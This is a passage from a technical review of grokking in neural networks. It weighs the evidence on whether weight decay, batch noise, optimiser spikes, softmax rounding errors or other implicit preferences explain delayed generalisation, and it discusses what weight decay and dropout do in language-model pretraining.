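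Rohin Shah, who had proposed a different explanation of grokking, objected in the comments that if the memorising circuits gave the right answers a probability close to 1, the gradients would be close to zero, and nothing except perhaps weight decay would weaken those circuits. Pope took the experiments of Power and colleagues, which suggest that randomness and weight decay speed up generalisation, as evidence for the theory. Shah replied that the same result follows from any theory that assumes both favour general circuits. He also thought that most networks probably do merge narrow circuits step by step, which gives smooth loss curves and leaves the oddity of grokking unexplained.

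In Shah's account, the network moves around more or less at random until it comes across the general solution, then quickly becomes confident in it. Pope objected that the change isn't quick. In a plot Pope took from Power and colleagues, validation accuracy rose between about step 30,000 and step 800,000. In a replication, validation loss began to fall about 10,000 steps before the floor of the training loss did.

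Shah suggested a test. If the network has already found the general solution when grokking starts, a much higher learning rate from that point should speed up the rest. The results were inconsistent:

- On modular addition, Tom Lieberum found that a tenfold increase shortened the grokking stage from about 1,700 steps to 150, while a hundredfold increase ruined accuracy.
- In Pope's own runs, a tenfold increase stopped the network from generalising, while a fiftyfold increase made it generalise sooner.
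- On permutations of five objects, no increase helped.
- On modular division, a fivefold increase worked very well from the start of training but destroyed the network's progress if it came during grokking.

Shah gave up the prediction. But these runs don't support Pope's account either, because a higher learning rate changes both the noise and the size of the steps. Pope proposed measuring how many examples each neuron matters for as training goes on, which would test the theory better, but had not done this when the post appeared.

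Kaarel and Dmitry discuss a similar idea in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*. A step that helps one example can break the memorised answer to another, whereas examples that share a circuit push in the same direction. In Dmitry and Nina Rimsky's experiments on modular addition, Adam and high learning rates made networks more likely to generalise instead of getting stuck on memorising. This held even when the runs with low learning rates had more epochs to compensate, and explicit regularisation was rarely necessary. The dialogue gives few numbers, and the experiments don't show whether noise or step size made the difference. Dmitry's preferred explanation was slingshots, which he attributed to the randomness in SGD, but later evidence contradicts that attribution.

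### Slingshots

A slingshot is a cycle that can begin once a network gets all its training examples right. The norm of the last layer grows rapidly, then the training loss spikes, the network briefly gets training examples wrong, and the norm levels off. Thilak and colleagues saw these cycles with Adam, AdamW and the similar optimiser RMSProp, but not with SGD. They also saw them in full-batch training on 200 images, so the cycles don't come from batch noise.

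Thilak and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular division without weight decay. It fitted its training data by about step 300, but its validation accuracy started to improve only after step 100,000. Improvements tended to coincide with the cycles. The features in the earlier layers barely changed while the norm grew, then changed quickly at the spikes. In their runs without explicit regularisation, grokking occurred almost only when there were slingshots.

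Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, plus a small constant ε. After memorisation, both the gradients and this average become tiny. If the gradients of some examples suddenly return, Adam divides them by an average that is still tiny and takes a huge step. Liu and colleagues traced the sudden return to a rounding error in the softmax. In their runs, typical updates to the last layer jumped from about 0.00001 to 0.0004, and the loss rose to roughly the level of guessing. The spikes disappeared when they used higher precision for the loss computation alone.

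Liu and colleagues confirmed that in modular division, test accuracy jumped with each spike, reaching 100% after 500,000 steps. They think the spikes repeatedly push the network out of its current solution and may help it reach a flatter one.

The evidence that grokking needs the spikes is weaker than it looks. Thilak and colleagues suppressed them by increasing Adam's ε, and at the largest value, 0.00001, the network didn't generalise within 500,000 steps. But a large ε also shrinks all of Adam's steps once the gradients fall below it, so the network may have failed to generalise because its weights had almost stopped changing, not because the spikes were gone.

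A better test is to remove the spikes without changing the optimiser. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) did this by correcting the rounding error.

| Task | Weight decay | Test accuracy with spikes | Test accuracy without spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b modulo 31 | Yes | 94% on average | 100% |
| a² + b² modulo 97 | No | Fell from 61% to 23% at a spike | Rose smoothly to 85% |

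With weight decay, the networks without spikes also grokked sooner in all five runs. Without weight decay, the spike did serious damage, and the corrected network generalised fairly well. But that network had reached 61% by about step 1,250, so it isn't an example of a long delay.

Barron and colleagues suggest why the spikes seemed helpful to Thilak and colleagues, whose networks had no weight decay and rescaled their activity to a standard size just before the output layer. In such a network, larger weights before the rescaling don't change the logits, but they make each step turn the weights by a smaller angle. Every spike enlarges the weights, so it acts like an unintended cut in the learning rate.

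Slingshots are unnecessary for grokking when weight decay is used. Nanda and colleagues saw them in their two-layer transformers, but many of their one-layer transformers grokked without any. They suspect that slingshots act as an implicit regulariser when there is no explicit one. Thilak and colleagues themselves found that weight decay gave similar accuracy much faster, and they suggest that stopping the weights from growing out of control may be what matters.

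Batch noise makes slingshots less likely, because a spike requires nearly all the examples to lose their gradient at the same time. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier with batches of 256 for a million steps and saw no spike. About half of the examples lost their gradient, but the gradients from the other half kept Adam's averages up to date. Slingshots are a form of implicit regularisation, as Chan says, but they come from Adam rather than SGD.

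### Can training do without the noise?

Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues both saw grokking with full-batch training, which has no batch noise, but they used AdamW. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* reports grokking with plain gradient descent in a network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. The network got every training sum right within a million steps, and its test accuracy jumped to 100% after roughly ten times as many steps. Weight decay can explain that timing, because 1/(ηλ) was five million steps.

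Gromov's networks rule out even more, because they grokked without batch noise, weight decay, random labels or slingshots. They also lacked the drift towards a large margin, because pushing their outputs beyond the targets would have raised their squared-error loss. Of the five effects, only the penalty from finite steps remained, and it fades as the error falls.

*The Order Is The Message* (2026) studies how the order of the batches affects learning, and cites Gromov's result as a case that its mechanism can't explain. It also cites grokking in kernel machines, which are not neural networks and don't train by SGD. The paper also discusses evidence from Grokfast, a method that speeds up grokking by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient and damping the rapidly changing part. If the network depended on batch noise to generalise, damping the noise should have delayed grokking.

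Batch noise might still help networks reach the general solution, even if they can reach it without that noise, as dropout noise did in the experiments of Wei and colleagues. The best place to test this would be just above the critical dataset size, where even a weak preference could decide which solution a network learns. If networks with the same optimiser and weight decay learned different solutions at different batch sizes, the noise would be the likely cause.

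*Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), by Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using all the images at every step. These networks did about as well as ones trained with SGD, but only after careful tuning and with an explicit penalty on large gradients, which replaced the implicit one that small batches add. So the randomness wasn't necessary, but the preference for small gradients that it produces apparently still helped.

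The noise matters least when no example repeats. In *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023), Vyas, Morwani and colleagues trained image and language models that saw each example only once. Small batches took less computation per step but didn't lead to better solutions. When they reduced the noise partway through a run, the loss quickly dropped to that of a run with little noise from the start, so the noisy run had been following much the same path. This fits both Pope's argument and the opposing view, because without repeated examples there are few narrow circuits for the noise to weaken.

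## Explanations that do without a regulariser

Gromov's networks reached the general solution without weight decay, batch noise or slingshots. Several researchers have concluded from results like this that weight decay isn't what makes networks grok. Their explanations have little in common, and some leave a larger role for a regulariser than the researchers suggest.

### From fixed features to learned ones

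Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that a network groks when it first fits its training data with the features it happened to start with and only later learns better ones. In the early "lazy" stage, the weights move so little that the output is nearly a linear function of the changes:

output ≈ starting output + (slopes at the start) · (changes in the weights).

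The slopes act as the network's features and stay fixed until the later "rich" stage, when the weights have moved far enough to change them.

Multiplying the network's output by a large constant α makes training lazier. Suppose the output is α(w² − 1), the single weight w starts at 1 and the target is 1. If α is 100, w only has to reach 1.005, and the output's slope with respect to w changes by 0.5%. If α is 0.1, w has to reach 3.3, and the slope more than triples. Large starting weights also make training lazy, which is how Kumar and colleagues explain the results of *Omnigrok*.

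Kumar and colleagues' main example is a small regression problem. The input x is a list of D random numbers, and the target is ½(β·x)², where β is a fixed direction. A neuron with weights w computes h = w·x and outputs h + (ε/2)h². The network averages its neurons' outputs and multiplies the result by α. They trained it with full-batch gradient descent on squared error, without weight decay.

Initially, the neurons point in random directions and their features are mostly linear. Linear features are useless for this target, because x and −x have the same target but a linear function gives them opposite outputs. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn the rule, while one that can turn its neurons towards β needs only on the order of D. For D = 100 inputs, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples compared with 100.

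The network can grok when the amount of training data is between those two. It first uses linear features to lower its training loss, which raises its test loss. Its neurons then turn towards β, and test loss falls. In one set of runs, the network never generalised from 50 examples, grokked with 120, and improved on training and test data together with 500.

This solution also needs its parts to line up. To match the target exactly, every neuron has to point along β or directly against it, and the neurons' linear terms have to cancel. When α is small, the theory of Kumar and colleagues predicts that the loss first drops at a time proportional to ln(1/(A₀α)), where A₀ is the neurons' initial overlap with β. The product model has the same logarithm when K = 2, and the useful term here is also a product of two factors because it contains the square of w. So the fixed-feature account explains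 why a poor solution comes first, but the need to line up can still explain why the better one takes time.

### What the rising norm shows

The parameter norm rose as this network generalised, and Kumar and colleagues treat this as a counterexample to theories based on weight decay. The rise shows that a network can generalise without its norm falling, but it is weak evidence about whether the general solution needs a smaller norm than memorising would. If β is scaled so that β·x has a variance of 1, the squared norm of the finished solution is 1/(αε) times that of the starting weights. The norm therefore has to rise whenever αε is below 1, however large a norm memorising would need.

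Varma and colleagues compare circuits that produce equally large logits. Kumar and colleagues instead compare the finished network with the memorising solution it found first, which was still close to the starting weights. A fairer comparison would use the smallest-norm memorising solution that fits the data equally well.

The same group trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, using 90% of the addition table, and the norm rose there too. In one such run, training accuracy was perfect by about epoch 2,000, and test accuracy followed at around epoch 3,000 to 4,000. This delay is short compared with those in the experiments that made grokking famous.

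Their best evidence from a more typical set-up comes from the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which they trained with AdamW. Changing only α could make the delay longer or remove it. With α at 0.5 and a weight decay of 1, the delay was long. Raising the weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back.

Kumar and colleagues speculate that weight decay speeds up grokking because it shrinks every weight, which disturbs the balance that keeps the features fixed. This would explain why stronger decay shortens the delay, but not why a network with too little data goes back to memorising. They also found that the transformer's loss soon differed from what fixed features would give, although the network still grokked much later. They therefore call the change from lazy to rich training sufficient but not necessary for a delay.

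The account also requires some training error to remain when the features begin to change, because the gradient of squared error is zero once the network fits the data exactly. In the regression example, the early solution fitted the data imperfectly, so learning better features still lowered the training loss. As long as moving towards the general solution lowers the training loss, no regulariser is needed to favour it.

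### Rounding errors that stop learning

Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero in theory, but a computer can round it to zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that networks without weight decay often fail to grok because of such rounding.

The softmax turns logits into probabilities by dividing each answer's e^z by the sum of e^z over all the answers. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so once the right answer's term is large enough, adding the others doesn't change the sum. The network then gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly zero, and training on that example no longer raises the right answer's logit.

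| Number format | Smallest share that registers when added to 1 | Lead at which a wrong answer disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | About 0.001 | 7 logits |
| 32-bit | About 0.0000001 | 16 logits |
| 64-bit | About 0.0000000000000002 | 36 logits |

Prieto and colleagues call this "Softmax Collapse". They trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, using the full batch and no weight decay. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, rounding set in before test accuracy began to improve. With more training data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when a large share of the examples no longer produced a gradient. Test accuracy rose further when the softmax used 64-bit numbers, and less when it used 16-bit numbers.

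They also deliberately set the gradients for the right answers to zero, and generalisation stopped in much the same way. This is good evidence that rounding caused the failure.

The proposed remedy, StableMax, replaces e^z with z + 1 when z is positive and with 1/(1 − z) when it is negative. If the right logit is x and a wrong one is −x, the wrong answer's term is 1/(1 + x)² times the right one's. At x = 16 this ratio is about 0.003, compared with about 10^(−14) under the ordinary softmax. With StableMax, networks grokked without weight decay on three standard tasks, including addition trained on 40% of the table, while their weights grew substantially.

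### Updates that only enlarge the logits

Rounding explains why some networks never generalise, but not why the others generalise so late. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to updates that make the network more confident without changing any of its answers. The simplest such update scales up all the weights together, which enlarges every logit in a ReLU network without biases.

In their networks, the updates soon pointed largely in this direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, reached 0.9 in the output layers. Their optimiser, ⊥Grad, removes this part of the gradient g at every step:

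g − (w·g / w·w) w,

where w is the list of all the weights. With ⊥Grad, networks generalised without first overfitting, in settings where they normally need weight decay. One run with the SGD version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

However, ⊥Grad restricts the parameter norm almost as strictly as the fixed-norm runs in *Omnigrok*. Each step is perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras the squared norm grows only by the squared length of the step. As in those runs, the network has to become more efficient to lower its loss. The success of ⊥Grad therefore fits the efficiency theory at least as well as it fits the alternative.

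StableMax is harder to reconcile with the view that weight decay is needed, because it puts no limit on the norm. But it doesn't remove every implicit preference. Prieto and colleagues point out that rounding cuts short the slow drift towards a large margin that Lyu and Li described. StableMax keeps the gradients from vanishing, so it may let some implicit preference act for longer. The experiment shows that the network can generalise without an explicit regulariser, but not that it would do so without any preference for the rule.

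Prieto and colleagues attribute two effects to weight decay. It keeps the logits small enough to avoid rounding errors, and it counteracts updates that only scale up the weights. Once scaling up the weights adds as much to the penalty as it takes off the cross-entropy, only updates that change the direction of the weights lower the total loss, and the network starts to generalise. Varma and colleagues describe almost the same balance and add that it favours whichever circuit needs the smaller norm.

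Ungrokking, in which a network that has already learned the rule goes back to memorising, is the best reason to keep that addition. Weight decay shouldn't cause this if it only kept learning going, and rounding errors don't explain it either.

Rounding can't be the only obstacle either. Shallow networks trained with squared error can grok without a regulariser. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which has no softmax and doesn't reward ever larger outputs. But they found that networks with more than one hidden layer didn't generalise in the same settings. This might be partly because extra factors make a circuit slower to start, as they do in the product model, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

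Singh and colleagues, who used a network that had already grokked to teach others, also used StableMax. They trained the networks that had no teacher on 30% of the table for addition or subtraction modulo 107. These networks grokked with weight decay, but with plain Adam and no decay they didn't grok within 15,000 steps. The smaller share of the table may have made them slower than the networks of Prieto and colleagues, but weight decay clearly can still affect how long a network takes to grok with StableMax.

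The delay also depends on how easily the network can memorise the training data. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual arbitrary symbol for each number with a random string of 14 binary digits, training and test accuracy rose together without a regulariser. This supports the idea that grokking requires a quick way to memorise, whatever later favours the general rule.

### Penalties on something other than the norm

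Singh and colleagues conclude from the rising weight norm of their student networks that weight decay and a falling norm don't explain grokking. But training these networks to match a teacher's probabilities also regularises them, because it discourages overconfident answers, as the paper notes.

Notsawo and colleagues have a better case against the special status of the norm, and it comes with a proof. They consider any penalty added to the training loss. If the penalty is weak and the starting weights meet certain conditions, training first fits the data near the starting point. It then takes a number of steps proportional to

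1 / (step size × penalty strength)

to bring the penalty close to the lowest value possible among the solutions that fit. If that solution is the general one, the network groks. Weight decay is just one example.

Which penalty works depends on the task. Suppose the true weights (a, b) are (1, 0) and the only training example gives the constraint 2a + b = 2. Weight decay leads to (0.8, 0.4), which also fits the example and has a smaller sum of squares than the true weights, 0.8 instead of 1. An L1 penalty leads to (1, 0), because its absolute values add up to 1, compared with 1.2 for (0.8, 0.4).

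Notsawo and colleagues ran a larger version with 30 measurements and 100 unknown weights, only five of them nonzero. The step size was 0.1 and the strength of the L1 penalty was 0.00001, so the natural unit of time was a million steps. The training error fell first, and the error in the estimated weights fell much later.

Weight decay can't solve this problem however long training lasts. The 30 measurements give no information about 70 of the 100 independent directions, and weight decay shrinks the weights to zero in those 70. With large starting weights, weight decay still produced a sudden late drop in the error, but not the right answer. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding". A late improvement on new data isn't enough to show that a model has found the rule.

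The same pattern appeared when the unknown was a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 2 with 70 visible entries. Penalising the nuclear norm, which favours low rank, worked. An L1 penalty on the entries worked only if the matrix was extremely sparse.

These results extend the hypothesis more than they contradict it. The shallow models needed a penalty that suited the rule. Deeper linear models could find sparse or low-rank solutions without an explicit penalty, because gradient descent favours such solutions in these models. This may be because, as in the product model, when each weight is a product of several factors, a weight that starts slightly larger grows much faster, so a few weights can fit the data before the rest have moved.

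### Losing the general solution again

A network that reaches the general solution without weight decay might not stay there. To test this, Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained networks for much longer than usual. They trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with squared error, starting weights eight times the normal size, and AdamW with weight decay set to zero.

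Test accuracy began to rise quickly after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around a million. By ten million steps it had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. In a variant with starting weights only four times the normal size, average test accuracy fell from 89% to 62%, and the average norm rose from 16.8 to 27.6.

With a weight decay of 0.01, accuracy fell slightly after its peak and then stayed close to it for a long time. The run lasted about 50 times the decay's natural timescale of 200,000 steps, so the decay had plenty of time to act.

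Prakash and Martin trace the collapse to a few extremely large weights, one of which reached −14.8. They found these weights by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix and looking for directions that were still much stronger than chance would produce. There were no such directions at peak accuracy, but after the collapse the first layer had 7.5 on average without weight decay and two with it. The layer's strongest direction, drawn as an image, resembled the digit 8, which suggests that the network had gone back to storing particular examples.

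If weight decay only helped get training moving, one would expect the opposite. But Adam may be part of the cause, because it can keep taking sizeable steps after plain gradient descent would nearly have stopped. The result also doesn't hold for every network. Xu's bracket network kept its algorithm without weight decay, and some of Verma's networks lost the general solution with weight decay still on.

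The accuracy of a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 also fell, from 97% to 68% on average. The abstract describes this as a collapse to chance, but chance would be below 1%. It is unclear whether that run used weight decay, so it is weak evidence about what decay does. At peak accuracy, three frequencies accounted for about 89% of the strength of the embedding. After the drop they accounted for about 12%, although the same three still dominated the pattern in the logits. The network had apparently kept the rule but added other content around it.

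### Does the general solution take up more room?

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues trained networks on small sets of images by drawing random weights until the network fit the data. These networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD. This suggests that most settings of the weights that fit the training data also generalise. If so, almost any search would find one that generalises, and neither SGD nor weight decay would have to favour it.

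Mingard and colleagues similarly concluded in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that the functions SGD tends to learn are, to a first approximation, the ones random weights would be most likely to produce given the training data. Smaller deviations depend on the optimiser and its tuning.

This account can also predict a critical dataset size. A random guess gets a sum modulo 113 right once in 113 times, so each extra training sum divides the share of random functions that fit by 113. The share of weight space that computes the rule stays the same. If that share were 2^(−10,000), an invented figure, accidental fits would fill more of weight space than the rule until there were about 1,466 training sums. A critical dataset size alone therefore doesn't prove that weight decay determines which solution the network learns.

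It is harder to explain why a network that groks memorises first, then finds the rule and keeps it. A random search with enough data would usually find the rule first and never memorise, while one with too little might find the rule but would soon leave it. So at least the early part of training can't resemble random sampling.

One way to repair the account is to add a random walk. In a network with many more weights than training examples, the weight settings that fit the training data may form one connected surface. Training would first reach the nearest part of this surface, where the network memorises. The noise in SGD would then move the weights randomly along the surface until they reached a part where the network generalises. Weight decay would help by confining the walk to smaller weights, leaving less to search.

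But networks also grok under full-batch training, which has no noise to cause a random walk, and the circuit in Nanda and colleagues' transformer grew steadily, which doesn't look like a chance discovery. The late collapse that Prakash and Martin observed is also hard to explain this way, because a network moving at random should mostly stay in the largest region of weight space. That collapse isn't a clean test, though, since the weights were still growing and the walk may not have settled.

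The results on images may not carry over to arithmetic. Many image classifiers do reasonably well on new images, and they differ by degrees. In modular addition, essentially one function generalises, and if the account is right, that function must be far more probable than any single alternative. A rough relationship across image classifiers is weak evidence about such an extreme case, and the smaller deviations that Mingard and colleagues set aside might determine which solution the network learns. The rival explanation that Pearce and colleagues mention assumes that memorising solutions take up more volume than general ones, and nobody has measured the two volumes in a network that groks.

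### How much of the hypothesis these accounts contradict

Varma and colleagues admit that their explanation is incomplete, because it relies on weight decay and networks sometimes grok without any, but they don't think this makes it wrong. They suspect that something else, such as the implicit regularisation of gradient descent, also favours the general solution, and that the speed at which a network moves to that solution depends on the sum of the two effects.

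Suppose the other effect were as strong as a weight decay of 0.01. Reducing the actual decay from 1 to 0.1 would then make the delay about nine times as long, but reducing it from 0.01 to zero would only double it. This would explain why grokking slows down with weaker decay but doesn't always disappear. But nobody has measured the other effect independently, so one could assume whatever size fits the results.

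Chan claimed only that regularisers favour the general solution, and the fixed-feature account is compatible with that. Kumar and colleagues reject the idea that the general solution must have the smaller norm, but they accept that weight decay can help a network reach it. Notsawo and colleagues' results with other penalties also fit Chan's claim, as long as "simple" can mean sparse or low-rank as well as small-norm. Both papers' results contradict the stronger view that networks grok because their norm falls.

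Prieto and colleagues disagree with the hypothesis more directly. If they are right, weight decay mostly removes obstacles to learning and doesn't determine which solution the network learns. The volume account goes further, because in it only the network and the data determine the solution. Neither account explains ungrokking under full-batch training with weight decay well.

Repeating that experiment without weight decay would be the most useful test. The researchers would start with a network that already has the rule, use StableMax to avoid rounding errors, and then remove most of the training data. If the network kept the rule without decay but lost it with decay, decay must have caused the switch to memorising. If it went back to memorising either way, something else would be causing the switch, and weight decay would matter less than the hypothesis implies.

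## Evidence from language models

Chan's comment began by objecting that the set-ups that produce grokking differ materially from the training of large language models. Unlike a language model, a network that learns modular addition goes through the same few thousand sums thousands of times, gets all of them right and has a single rule to find.

Language models see most of their training text about once. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the largest models with published training methods learn from tens of trillions of tokens. Language models never get every training example right, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. Their loss stays well above zero, so training doesn't reach the stage where weight decay is almost the only thing still changing the weights.

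A language model also needs many circuits, and Varma and colleagues expect those for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on to differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they form. But their explanation of grokking requires two distinct groups of circuits, an inefficient one that forms quickly and an efficient one that forms slowly, with nothing in between. They add that efficiency is harder to define for a circuit that can't get perfect training accuracy by itself.

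AdamW, which includes weight decay, was still the standard optimiser for language models in late 2026, according to *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026). *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses a decay of 0.1 as its standard value. Dropout has largely disappeared. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces its decline from a rate of 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT and GPT-2, and then to no reported use in Meta's LLaMA models.

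### What weight decay does when the text is new

Weight decay helps even when a model sees each text only once and so has few memorised answers to remove. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 for 50,000 steps. Without decay, it did about as well on new text as on its training text, so there was no overfitting to prevent. A decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss, although a penalty that trades fit for smaller weights should have raised it.

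D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay acts like a higher learning rate because it shrinks the weights. The length of Adam's steps depends little on the size of the gradient, so a step changes the direction of the weights more when the weights are small. A step of length 1 turns a list of weights of length 100 by at most about 0.6 degrees, and one of length 50 by about 1.1 degrees. To test this, they trained a model without decay, adjusting its learning rate so that the ratio of learning rate to weight norm matched that of a run with decay. With 32-bit numbers, the losses of the two runs followed the same curve throughout training.

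Matching the learning rate wasn't enough with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language-model training. It stores the fractional part of a number with 7 bits, compared with 23 in the standard 32-bit format. In longer-context runs at a learning rate of 0.001, all the models without weight decay broke down late in training, while those with it remained stable. A lower learning rate also prevented the breakdown but slowed learning. Prieto and colleagues explain grokking in a similar way, with weight decay mainly keeping numerical problems from stopping learning.

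The strength of the decay also determines how long a training step keeps affecting the weights. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes the weights under AdamW as a running average of past updates, in which older updates gradually fade. The timescale is 1/(ηλ), the same as for the drift after memorisation. In the GPT-2 runs, the learning rate fell from 0.0006 to 0.00006, so with a decay of 0.1, training lasted about 1.7 of these units. Nanda and colleagues' networks needed 5 to 10 units to grok. So even if a language model memorised something early, the usual decay might not have time to remove it.

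This timescale may explain why researchers disagree about how strong weight decay should be. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that at 20 training tokens per weight, the best decay was 0.5 or 0.6 for models with up to a billion weights and 1.0 for a four-billion-weight model. Models trained on more text for their size did best with less decay. But *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that when the text didn't repeat, a decay of 1.0 gave a worse loss than 0.1 at every compute budget. The learning rate and the number of steps affect the total amount of decay as much as λ does, so the same λ can produce weak decay in one study and strong decay in another.

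*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that weight decay works better when it falls to about an eleventh of its starting strength than when it stays constant. If weight decay mainly served to remove memorised answers late in training, we would expect it to matter most at the end. The evidence on new text therefore favours the view that weight decay helps the optimiser, but gives little information about whether it favours general circuits.

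D'Angelo and colleagues go further and conclude that "weight decay is never useful as an explicit regularizer", even for image classifiers that see their data many times. In their experiments, image classifiers with the same final weight norm and training loss had different test errors, depending on the learning rate used earlier in training. The researchers suggest that weight decay keeps the cross-entropy from approaching zero, so the noise in SGD continues to push the network towards flatter solutions. If so, weight decay would work together with SGD by sustaining the noise, which does not last in the usual grokking experiments. However, the claim that decay never regularises directly is harder to defend when language models are trained repeatedly on the same text.

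### Training on the same text many times

Language-model training comes closest to the conditions of the hypothesis when text is repeated, because memorising it then lowers the training loss without helping on new text. Repetition is also becoming more relevant in practice. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computing power spent on training language models quadruples.

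Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes through the text made the loss on new text rise while the training loss kept falling. Larger models didn't solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes together, the loss on new text fell steadily as model size increased.

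| Weights | Peak learning rate | Passes | Weight decay | Length of run in units of 1/(ηλ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million, usual decay | 0.001 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 15 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 29 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 10 |

(The last column is a rough calculation that assumes 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step and allows for the falling learning rate.)

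The calculation suggests that the usual weight decay barely had time to take effect, while the tuned runs lasted at least as long, in these units, as the runs in which small networks grokked. It also qualifies the finding that larger models need stronger decay. From the smallest model to the largest, the best decay quadrupled but the learning rate fell to a third of its value, so their product rose by only a third.

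With strong weight decay, the loss fell slowly at first, then quickly near the end of training. Training loss and loss on new text fell together, so this isn't grokking. D'Angelo and colleagues saw a similar late drop on text that didn't repeat and attributed it to the falling learning rate, which reduces the noise in the updates.

Stronger weight decay also helps much larger models. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports benchmark scores for models with 12.6 billion weights, each trained on 252 billion tokens. Some were trained on smaller datasets, repeated several times to reach that total.

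| Passes | Default decay (0.0316) | Twice the default | Three times the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of what the model lost by training on the text ten times. The paper suggests raising the decay in proportion to the square root of the number of passes. At ten passes, that is slightly more than three times the default, but twice the default did better.

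Lovelace and colleagues measured how much decay reduces overfitting. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion weights, for up to 16 passes, and fitted a formula for the loss on new text:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U.

Here N is the number of weights, U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the next two terms are the losses from having too small a model and too little text. The last term is the damage from repetition, which in this formula doubles if the model is twice as large or there is half as much distinct text. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%.

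The benefit of the stronger decay therefore depends on how much the text repeats. With 250 million distinct tokens, the formula predicted that stronger decay would start to help at about 3 × 10^18 operations of training compute. Using roughly three times that compute, Lovelace and colleagues trained the configuration that the formula predicted would be best for each decay strength. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was 20.3 with strong decay and 23.1 with the usual decay.

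These results support the claim that weight decay counters memorising, but they fit the claim about "enough data" less well, because decay helps language models most when there is little distinct text for the size of the model. This finding can be reconciled with the claim, because a model with plenty of text memorises little, which leaves less for decay to correct. None of these experiments shows a critical dataset size, and different rules in a language would probably have different critical sizes.

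Other results suggest that the benefit isn't specific to weight decay. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares making a model larger with running the text through the same layers several times. On repeated text, models that reused layers matched the best loss of larger models with tuned weight decay, using 2.2 times less compute. Tuning weight decay in the models that reused layers lowered their loss by at most 0.02. These models have fewer separate weights for storing examples, so sharing weights may have some of the same effect as weight decay in a larger model.

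Small models may also need strong weight decay. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating the training data more required much stronger decay, especially in small models, and that a model with only 30 million weights needed a decay as high as 1.6. Kim and colleagues found that larger models needed stronger decay, but they compared models trained on the same amount of text. *Bridging* compared models at the same number of tokens per weight, so its small models were trained on less text and probably had fewer steps in which the decay could act.

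Kim and colleagues got the best results from their smallest batches when they trained for one pass at a fixed learning rate, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that batch size materially affects results on repeated text. Smaller batches add noise, but they also give the model more steps for the same number of passes, so these results aren't clear evidence that the noise favours general solutions.

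All these studies measure loss or benchmark scores, not circuits. They show that strong decay improves predictions on new text, but not that the model has replaced memorised answers with rules. The learning-rate test of D'Angelo and colleagues could help show why decay works here. A model would be trained on repeated text without decay, but with the same ratio of learning rate to weight norm as a model trained with it. If it overfitted just as little, the effect of decay on the optimiser would explain the benefit. If it overfitted more, the penalty on large weights would matter in its own right.

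### Dropout in language models

When text doesn't repeat, dropout makes language models worse. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, on 10 billion tokens, and trained Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights on another collection of text. They compared dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Models without dropout had a lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering, though their advantage was marginal on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also hurt performance.

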